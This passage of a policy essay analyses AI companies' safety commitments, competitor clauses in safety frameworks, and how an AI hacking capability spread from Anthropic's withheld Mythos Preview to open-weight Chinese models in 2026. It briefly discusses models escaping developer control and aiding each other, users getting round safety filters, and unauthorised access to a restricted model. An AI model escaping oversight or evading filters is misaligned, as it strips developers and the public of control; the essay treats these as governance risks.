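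This matters because theft can suddenly end a closed model's scarcity. But a low security score may mean only that a company discloses little about its security. Wang and colleagues accepted that publishing every detail of a security system could weaken it, but argued that companies could reveal more than they do, since for every question at least one company had found something it could safely publish.

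A zero in the study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of compliance. The companies had promised to publish such evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, so the scores measure documented compliance, and actual compliance could be higher. It could also be lower in some cases, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

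### Why later signatories scored lower

These results can't show that a norm weakens as more companies sign up to it. The average score was 69% for the seven original signatories and 53% for all 16, but adding companies with lower scores reduces an average even if nobody's behaviour changes. Showing that growth had weakened the norm would require evidence that the original seven became less careful after the others joined, and Wang and colleagues scored each company only once.

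The July and September groups both had more than 15 months before the scoring ended, so time is not a good explanation for the gap between them. Apple had only five months, which may explain some of its result.

Size and age don't explain much either. Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, came last. Anthropic, founded in 2021, came second, far ahead of IBM, which is more than a century old. Among the companies that signed in September, the four biggest established ones (Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce) averaged 48% and the other four 42%, a small difference for so few companies.

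Some commitments may not have suited the later signatories, but a poor fit could raise scores as well as lower them. Wang and colleagues thought that some commitments, such as protecting model parameters, made little sense for companies that mostly use other people's models. But fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they had no model that produced either. Recalculating from the published scores without these two commitments gives an average of 68% for the July group and 40% for the September group, which widens the gap slightly, from 24 points to 28.

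Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, separates high scores from low ones better than any other factor. Its six members at the end of 2024 took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. All six were July signatories. The only other July signatory, Inflection, scored no better than Adobe, so signing early was not enough to produce a high score. The Forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies keep such commitments, and these may have raised its members' scores. But journalists and politicians were also watching these six companies most closely, and the companies had the most reason to write about safety. Sixteen companies are too few to separate these explanations.

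Wang and colleagues suspected that the July signatories' existing practices already fitted the commitments better, which seems the most likely explanation. The White House began with companies that were already testing their models and publishing reports about them, then invited others with different businesses. If so, the lower scores reflect who joined and when, and are weak evidence that a norm decays as its membership grows. They are better evidence that the number of signatories is a poor measure of how widely the commitments are followed, because that number more than doubled in a year while most of the newcomers could show evidence of doing less than half of what they had promised.

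### What is left of the commitments

Neither set of promises was publicly abandoned. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, but this did not cancel the White House commitments, which were company promises rather than government rules. The companies said they would keep them until regulation covered the same issues, but nobody is responsible for deciding when that has happened. The European Union's AI Act now covers some of the same ground, so a company could argue in late 2026 that the commitments have already lapsed. Anthropic has maintained a web page listing each of its commitments and what it did about them, which Wang and colleagues recommended as a model for the other companies.

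The Seoul commitments have had a more lasting effect because they produced documents that outsiders can read and compare. A company that had published nothing by late 2025 was months past its deadline and had faced no formal penalty. For the companies that did publish, the promises that matter in late 2026 are those in their own safety frameworks. Companies can rewrite these frameworks at any time, and several have.

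## AI safety commitments that depend on rivals, 2023 to July 2026

Some of these revisions included a competitor clause, which lets a company relax or drop a safeguard depending on what other companies do, for example if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker protection. These clauses are useful evidence about whether safety norms depend on there being few capable developers, because the companies wrote down in advance when they might stop keeping a promise.

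By October 2025, 13 organisations had published a safety framework. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) identifies at least six that compared their own models with what others had already made available: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The researchers, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, accept this "marginal risk" approach in principle. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to measure the total risk well, so it is often more practical to estimate how much risk a model adds.

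A company's safety standard depends on what it compares its model with, which could be a world without AI, the models of 2023, its own previous model or a rival's current one. If it chooses the rival's model, its standard can fall whenever a competitor is careless. Other industries rarely set standards this way. European transport regulators ask whether a new system is at least as safe as the best existing ones. Williams and colleagues found it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

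### Anthropic's emergency exception

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. When a model reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have the next level of safeguards ready. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause development and release.

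Under the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help in the defence. It would do so only in consultation with government. A competitor that was merely less careful would not have triggered this exception.

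In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its earlier clause with a much broader one. Anthropic might now lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and urge the US government to regulate, whereas the earlier clause had promised only to consult the government.

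Under this clause, a single careless rival was enough to release Anthropic from its promise to pause. The number of developers mattered only because more developers meant more chances that one would be careless. The clause was in a footnote, and many people went on believing that the promise was unconditional. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, criticised Anthropic for not correcting them.

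### Version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on every developer and no single developer can control it. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

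The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised unconditionally to keep its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it said were not "hard commitments", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

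Stronger measures became recommendations to the industry, including some that Anthropic had previously set out as its own commitments. The most important is security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model's parameters, roughly what RAND calls Security Level 4.

Williams and Freund pointed out that Anthropic had also reversed its starting point. Its old policy began with strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals had weaker ones, whereas the new one begins with weaker safeguards that it must strengthen only if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters a great deal because companies know little about each other. With perfect information, the two rules might often give the same result. But a company that was unsure about its rivals had to keep its safeguards under the old rule, and has no duty to add any under the new one.

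Anthropic added a check on arguments from marginal risk. It applies when Anthropic concludes that the whole industry's models are very dangerous but wants to go ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway. Its risk report must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what Anthropic did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, must both approve the report. This makes the reasoning more visible, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

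Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which it believed would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the footnote, which would have tempted it to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

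Their main worry was that Anthropic would have less of its reputation at stake. Under the old policy, it would have faced intense public scrutiny for breaking its promise if it had released a model without adequate safeguards. It will probably face less if it publishes a report admitting that the risk is too high and defending the release anyway. They also feared that companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's would weaken them without publishing anything extra in return.

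The Future of Life Institute also pointed out weakened pause commitments in its AI Safety Index of July 2026. The institute called in 2023 for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models and campaigns for such pauses, so it has a stake in the finding, but Anthropic's own documents support it. Mistral replied by raising the problem of concentrated power. This is a real drawback of relying on scarcity to maintain a norm, because the few companies that have a capability also hold the power that comes with it.

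### What Appendix A requires

An appendix to the policy lists Anthropic's commitments in three situations. Two of them depend on a "highly capable" model. In version 3.0, that meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release until it can, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
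| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

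Anthropic's promise for when it is in the lead comes very close to a safety norm that depends on few developers having the capability. Anthropic accepts a duty to delay while it alone has the capability, and the duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rival's progress can therefore end the duty even if Anthropic's model is no safer than before.

The table has no entry for what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The appendix would not require Anthropic to delay in that situation, or if all its rivals were careful but it couldn't find strong evidence of this.

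A simple model shows how quickly the number of rivals matters. Suppose that Anthropic has a 70% chance of getting strong evidence that any given rival is careful, and that these chances are independent. The probability that it gets such evidence about all n rivals is

0.7ⁿ

A developer with no rivals has a duty to delay because of its lead. The chance of such a duty falls to 70% with one rival, 34% with three and 17% with five, so most of the protection is lost while only a few developers are at the frontier.

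Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps all three situations. In April, Anthropic made the only addition to the appendix, a statement that it may also pause in other cases and would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic says this was already true of version 3.0. The statement does not require Anthropic to pause in those cases.

The definition of "highly capable", which determines when the duties to delay begin, also changed, though less obviously. By July a model qualified if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seemed to have doubled the pace of AI progress. For example, if a model's effective computing power normally grows 9-fold each year, doubling the pace would mean two years' growth in one, or 81-fold (9²).

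Anthropic also clarified that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if AI tools have made it dramatically faster than it would have been without them. It reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress might not lead there. This definition is sensible, but it means that an edit elsewhere in the document can postpone the duties in Appendix A without changing the appendix.

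Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. It would still need good evidence about its rivals before it had a duty to delay, and companies have strong reasons to hide such evidence. METR, which had just examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. A competitor that wanted to apply a clause like Appendix A to Anthropic would have to do so without that evidence.

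### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had no competitor clause in their first frameworks and added one later. The wording below was in force in October 2025, except where the table gives an earlier version.

| Company | Date | What the framework provided |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones |
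| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It dropped that line, but might lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones |

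OpenAI attached the most conditions. Before making an adjustment, it had to confirm rigorously that the other developer had such a model, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment. Its safeguards also had to remain "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". This last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but the weaker the other developer's safeguards are, the further this condition lets OpenAI lower its own.

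Google DeepMind is a partial exception to the trend, because in its revision it removed its most explicit statement that its conduct might depend on what others did. The company still argued that certain safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organisations adopted them. This claim is weaker than the statement it removed, since a company can believe a safeguard would work better if everyone adopted it and still adopt it alone.

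Meta's test asked whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Read literally, this test can work when one developer has a dangerous capability but fail as soon as two do. Suppose Meta and a rival each have a model that would let a terrorist make a weapon. The terrorist could use either, so if both developers applied the test, neither model would count as critical, even though removing both would prevent the attack. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice, so Meta may not interpret it this literally.

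Microsoft's and Amazon's commitments were vaguer. Microsoft considered what a model added beyond existing tools, including open-weight models, while Amazon considered what it added beyond public research and tools such as internet search.

### The argument for competitor clauses

If a safeguard costs money and prevents no harm, because anyone it stops can go to a rival, the company would do better to spend the money elsewhere. The same reasoning applies in the withholding example with n rivals, and it is correct for harms that a single careless developer can cause in full.

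A further step in the argument against pausing alone is that a company that stops developing AI also loses revenue, staff and influence. Anthropic believes that careful companies improve the whole field by example. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he wrote, other companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. He conceded that the method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also accelerates the field.

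This argument depends on Anthropic being right that it is more careful than the companies that would overtake it. Every developer has a reason to believe that about itself. If several do, each will conclude that it is too dangerous to stop while the others continue, even if all of them would prefer to stop together. Amodei's remedy, a law that binds everyone, is consistent with the argument, but until such a law exists, any company can use the argument to justify continuing.

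The argument from competition also justifies less than the clauses allow. A company that pauses might lose its place at the frontier, but keeping a filter on questions about pathogens puts it at a much smaller disadvantage. A company could promise to keep such filters whatever its rivals did, while refusing to promise a pause. Anthropic has roughly done this since February 2026. In this respect, version 3.0 of its policy is firmer than the one it replaced, in which the footnote applied to every safeguard.

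### GovAI's objections

Williams and colleagues broke the decision to lower a safeguard into three judgements and argued that a company could easily get each of them wrong.

Before lowering its safeguards in response to a rival, a developer must determine that the rival's model has passed the capability threshold. Companies struggle to do this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't tell whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a developer might have to rely on published test scores, which may be incomplete or exaggerated. If it overestimates the rival's model, it will lower its safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist.

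The company must also establish that the rival's safeguards are weaker, but it may underestimate them. Developers keep some safeguards secret, since describing a filter in detail can help people get round it. Outsiders can't observe other safeguards because developers apply them before releasing a model. Two companies can also use different methods that work equally well.

Finally, the developer must show that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. For deliberate misuse, this requires that malicious people know about the model with weaker safeguards, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubted the first two conditions and thought the third unlikely. A would-be poisoner may use the most famous chatbot, so weakening its safeguards would increase the risk even if a more obscure model already answered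 the same questions.

The argument mostly fails for accidents, because harm grows with the number of users. Suppose that without a certain safeguard, a model gives disastrous medical advice to one user in a million each year. If a company with 10 million users drops the safeguard, about 10 people a year will be harmed. If a company with 200 million users then does the same, about 200 more will be harmed each year. The total harm rises 21-fold, even though the second company's model adds no new ability.

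The risk of losing control of a model also increases with each careless developer. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping their developers' control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. Escaped models might help each other, which would increase the risk further.

If OpenAI had to confirm a rival's capabilities and safeguards rigorously, these difficulties might prevent it from ever using its clause, and the clause would do little damage. But OpenAI decides for itself what counts as rigorous, and it would do so while a competitor was gaining on it.

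Williams and colleagues also raised a legal risk. If a worker develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it, each mine could argue that the worker would have become ill without exposure in that mine. Some courts would still hold all five liable. If courts treated AI developers the same way, a company could not use its rivals' carelessness as a defence, and a safeguard it had used in the past would be evidence that it had known about the danger. Liability could therefore support a norm that the company's own framework lets it abandon.

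### How small increases add up

Even a company that made all these judgements correctly could contribute to a large increase in risk. Suppose that an industry considers a 5% increase in total risk too small to matter. One company weakens a safeguard and raises the risk by 5%. The next company takes the new level as its baseline and does the same. After twelve such steps the risk is

1.05¹² ≈ 1.80

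times its original level, an increase of 80%, although no company ever exceeded the limit. After fifteen steps it has more than doubled.

A fixed baseline would prevent this. If every company had to measure the total increase from the starting level, the second step would bring it to 10.25% and break the limit. The figures are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep" from using marginal risk.

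A company can comply fully with its safety framework while the protection the framework describes gets weaker. It still complies if it lowers a safeguard under a competitor clause, or if it rewrites the framework first. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. The lapse was trivial, and Anthropic reasonably explained that rushed tests are worse tests. But because compliance can hide weaker protection, what a framework covers and what effect it has are better measures.

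### Diffusion, rivalry, cost or politics

The dates of these clauses don't fit well with the idea that safety norms collapse when a capability spreads. Companies wrote them between October 2024 and February 2026, when only a handful of firms could build the most capable models. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". The sentence was still in the policy in July 2026.

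The wide spread of capabilities probably explains some of the wording. Microsoft and Google DeepMind compared their models with already publicly available ones, which matter because anyone can use them. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses refer to another developer in the singular.

Rivalry among a few companies fits better, and it is the reason Anthropic emphasised. A simple calculation also suggests that the first few rivals do most of the damage. Suppose that each of n developers has safeguards that score anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal likelihood. The average score of the weakest is then

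100 ÷ (n + 1)

The weakest developer's expected score is 50 when there is one developer, about 17 when there are five and 2 when there are fifty. If every developer is free to lower its standards towards those of the weakest, about 70% of the fall between one developer and fifty occurs by the fifth. Real developers copy one another, so their scores would be less spread out and the fall would be smaller.

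How hard each promise was to keep, rather than rivalry, explains why Anthropic dropped some and kept others, since its rivals were the same in every case. In Anthropic (2026), a statement of its reasons for the new policy, the company said it had been able to implement ASL-3 safeguards alone at reasonable cost, and it kept them. It thought the requirements at higher levels might be impossible to meet without collective action. RAND described its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable spy agencies, as "currently not possible" for anyone, so even a company with no competitors would have had trouble keeping a promise to reach it.

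The timing also suggests that the burden of complying mattered. Once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic's old policy required the company to make a detailed case that it had contained the risks. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that this was becoming hard to rule out. Version 3.0 of the policy, published two weeks later, replaced the threshold with a much higher one and no longer committed Anthropic to making that case. The announcement can't have caused a rewrite of this size, which must have taken longer than two weeks to prepare, but it does show that a demanding obligation was getting close.

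Anthropic had made a similar change the year before without citing rivals. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk, because the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round its filters. That may well be right, but Anthropic made the change just eight days before it first used ASL-3.

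Anthropic also named politics as a cause. It had always expected to be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, and had hoped that governments would recognize the danger and step in by the time those safeguards were needed. By 2026 it judged that safety had won little support in Washington, where competitiveness and growth took priority. California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish frameworks, but these rules do not oblige a developer to match a rival's strongest promises. Anthropic's old policy had been a temporary measure until governments legislated, much as the biologists' moratorium was until the NIH issued its guidelines, which took two years.

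Anthropic gave another reason, unrelated to its competitors. It had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than expected, because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but this did not prove they were dangerous. It therefore could not show other companies or governments clear evidence that it was time to act.

The evidence suggests that the promises became harder to keep before anyone outside the company that made them was ready to enforce them or share the burden. Rivalry added to the difficulty, but a few rivals were enough to do so, and nothing suggests that the promises would have lasted if the number of developers had stayed the same. Most of this evidence comes from one company, which published more about its reasoning than its competitors did and had an interest in presenting it favorably.

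Later events are consistent with the explanation that developers show restraint when it puts them at little disadvantage. In November 2026, nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it postponed its newest model by six weeks to improve its safeguards, and Amodei said he might extend the delay, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). In an essay that month, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Rivalry had not prevented all restraint, but a six-week delay is a much smaller disadvantage than a pause with no fixed end.

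## An AI hacking capability spreads, April to December 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it believed could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause about six weeks earlier, but it still kept the model off general sale. By the end of August, anyone with enough hardware could expect to run a Chinese model that came close to it. Outsiders can date nearly every step in between, so the episode is a good test of what withholding a model achieves while the capability spreads.

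| Date in 2026 | Event | Who gained access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations that make or protect software |
| April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared | OpenAI's customers |
| 2 June | Anthropic widened its programme | About 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Mythos 5; Fable 5, with safeguards, came out the same month | A wider public |
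| About 12 June | The US government ordered both suspended | Nobody; users lost access |
| 16 June | Z.ai published GLM-5.2 | Anyone |
| 14 August | Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 | Security partners and subscribers to its coding service |
| 28 August | GLM-5.3's parameters due for publication | Anyone |
| 6 October | Anthropic opened three tiers of access for security work | Professionals who qualify |

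### Why Anthropic held Mythos Preview back

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the plan, under which eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find flaws in their own products and in open-source code. More than 40 others that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

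Anthropic predicted that other developers would soon have the same capabilities, and that some of those developers might not be committed to using them safely. It also hoped to sell models of this class to everybody once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. So it withheld the model to give defenders a head start.

The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

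Some people suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which distinguishes finding a weakness from turning a known weakness into a working exploit. An attacker needs both skills. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, mostly of the second skill, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It was unclear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding weaknesses.

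*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports a clear improvement, with the biggest gains in simulated attacks that take many steps. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack on one simulated network in three of ten attempts, and no other model had finished it.

GPT-5.5, which was publicly available, was two to three months ahead of Epoch's trend. The extra capability that only Anthropic controlled in April therefore amounted to roughly four or five months of ordinary progress, though both estimates are rough.

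*6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) reports that amateur sleuths on the chat service Discord got into Mythos Preview without permission while access to the model was most restricted. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, supports open-weight models and used the incident to argue that closed ones are less secure than people assume.

### June 2026

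Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced that access would be extended to organisations in more than 15 countries, including many in the power, water and healthcare sectors. Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. Within ten days it released Mythos 5, which was modestly better than the Preview, and Fable 5, which had safeguards for wider use.

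The US government was apparently not reassured. Anthropic announced that it had received an export control directive to suspend all access to both models. *Model Panic*, from the American think tank R Street, dates the shutdown to 12 June and attributes it to the Commerce Department's concerns about cyber risk. The order affected users worldwide. The shutdown had probably ended by mid-August, because Lambert was then comparing a new Chinese model with Fable 5 and other "leading public American models".

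Within days of the order, the Beijing company Z.ai published GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. US government testers who assessed the model date its release to 16 June, while R Street gives 13 June and Lambert gives 22 June. The Commerce Department could order Anthropic to cut off its users, but it had no similar way to cut off people who had downloaded GLM-5.2. The order therefore restricted the company that had taken more precautions.

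Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* on 26 June that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, no longer believed anyone could keep these capabilities from malicious people, and he agreed. This was reasonable as a forecast, but GLM-5.2 was still well short of Mythos Preview.

### How to measure the open-weight lag

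Suppose an open-weight model comes out on one date with a certain score. The lag is the time since a closed model first reached that score:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model that did as well

AISI's July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, applies this idea in two ways. In the first, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight normally need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched one from five months before.

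In the second, models had to plan and carry out a long attack on a simulated network without help. The attack on one network of about 20 machines had 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI put less weight on this result because it had few such networks, and because a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan.

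AISI therefore estimated an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, shorter than the 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result for the same model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matches its hacking skills to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and its overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

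| Estimate | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking, open-weight models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
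| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The last estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch tested a different model with a different index, so the estimate doesn't show that the lag grew after July. Results also differ by method on whether hacking spreads faster than other abilities. For GLM-5.2, CAISI found a shorter lag in hacking than in general ability, while Epoch AI had put the general lag at only four months.

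Models only a few months apart can also differ greatly in ability. On ExploitBench, a test in which models try to exploit 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% and Mythos Preview at 57%. GLM-5.2 was "four months behind" because it had caught up with a model from February, before the jump in April. AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

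Release dates also make Chinese developers look closer to American ones than they are. Lambert's Interconnects essay *GLM-5.3* suggests that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months and have better models internally. But release dates are the right dates for estimating how long defenders have, because outsiders cannot attack anyone with a model until it leaves the laboratory.

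### The cost of an attempt

The open-weight models in AISI's study also cost less to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The V4-Pro figure is partly misleading because the model got less far on the network. A fairer comparison uses only tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time. On those, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents, about a forty-fifth as much.

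Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser from fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000. This finding supports Project Zero's decision, two weeks later, to stop withholding details of a flaw after the software's maker has published a fix.

Hardware will probably become less of an obstacle. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the best models. If hacking ability follows the same pattern, which nobody has shown, a home computer could run a model about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview by about April 2027.

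### GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it withheld the parameters for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company first gave selected security partners access in controlled settings. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, every improvement over GLM-5.2 came from further training of the same base model, and the hacking ability grew faster than Z.ai expected. Z.ai must have expected some improvement, though, because Axios found that it had deliberately let the model practise hacking tasks.

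Z.ai published these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, known flaws reproduced | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench, average score | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, successes out of 869 in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym means little, because Epoch suspects that the best models are already near the highest score the test allows. The other two tests show a large improvement, but GLM-5.3 still scored far below that summer's American models.

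It is less certain whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview. The evidence probably shows only that it was close. GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's test, near the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, but Z.ai's set-up may produce higher scores, since it gave GLM-5.2 a slightly higher score than CAISI did. Counting Epoch's lag of 6 to 7 months back from the end of August gives January or February, which is before Mythos Preview, while counting back from Epoch's publication in October gives March or April.

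Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, one company had a model that nearly reached this class.

### What the head start bought

By early June the first partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Epoch counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations had entered in public records. In April the count was 142% above the 2025 baseline, and in May it was 262% above. The makers of the affected software knew about these flaws before most attackers had a comparable tool.

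But Anthropic described checking, reporting and patching flaws as the new bottleneck, and did not say in its June announcement how many flaws had been fixed in total. The release of GLM-5.3's parameters was planned for 87 days after that announcement. To fix 10,000 flaws in that time, the roughly 50 original partners would have had to fix about 115 a day between them, or more than two each, even if they found no more.

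Withholding also wasn't the reason for everything the partners found. Epoch pointed out that the increase might have come largely from the money that Anthropic and OpenAI put into searching, and that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of Anthropic's examples. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, but curl's maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview's clearest advantage to defenders was that they wasted less time on false alarms in most software. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes a security executive at Cisco making a similar point.

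So Anthropic might have achieved part of the same result by paying people to search with a model that was already on sale. Z.ai would have needed time to catch up even if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview, so keeping it private caused at most part of the delay. The head start's length depended roughly on how hard such a model was to build. By holding the model back, Anthropic controlled who could use the best version in the meantime.

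Those months could still matter a great deal. Suppose that defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every four months and nobody adds new ones. After t months, the share still open to attack is

0.5^(t/4)

If an open-weight model had been released on 7 April, all of the flaws would still have been unfixed. By 28 August, 4.7 months later, 44% would have remained. On the same assumption, Z.ai's two-week delay reduced the number of unfixed flaws by about 8%. The repair rate is invented, and real software gains new flaws all the time, but the comparison gives a sense of how little a two-week delay can do.

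### The argument about an open-weight Mythos

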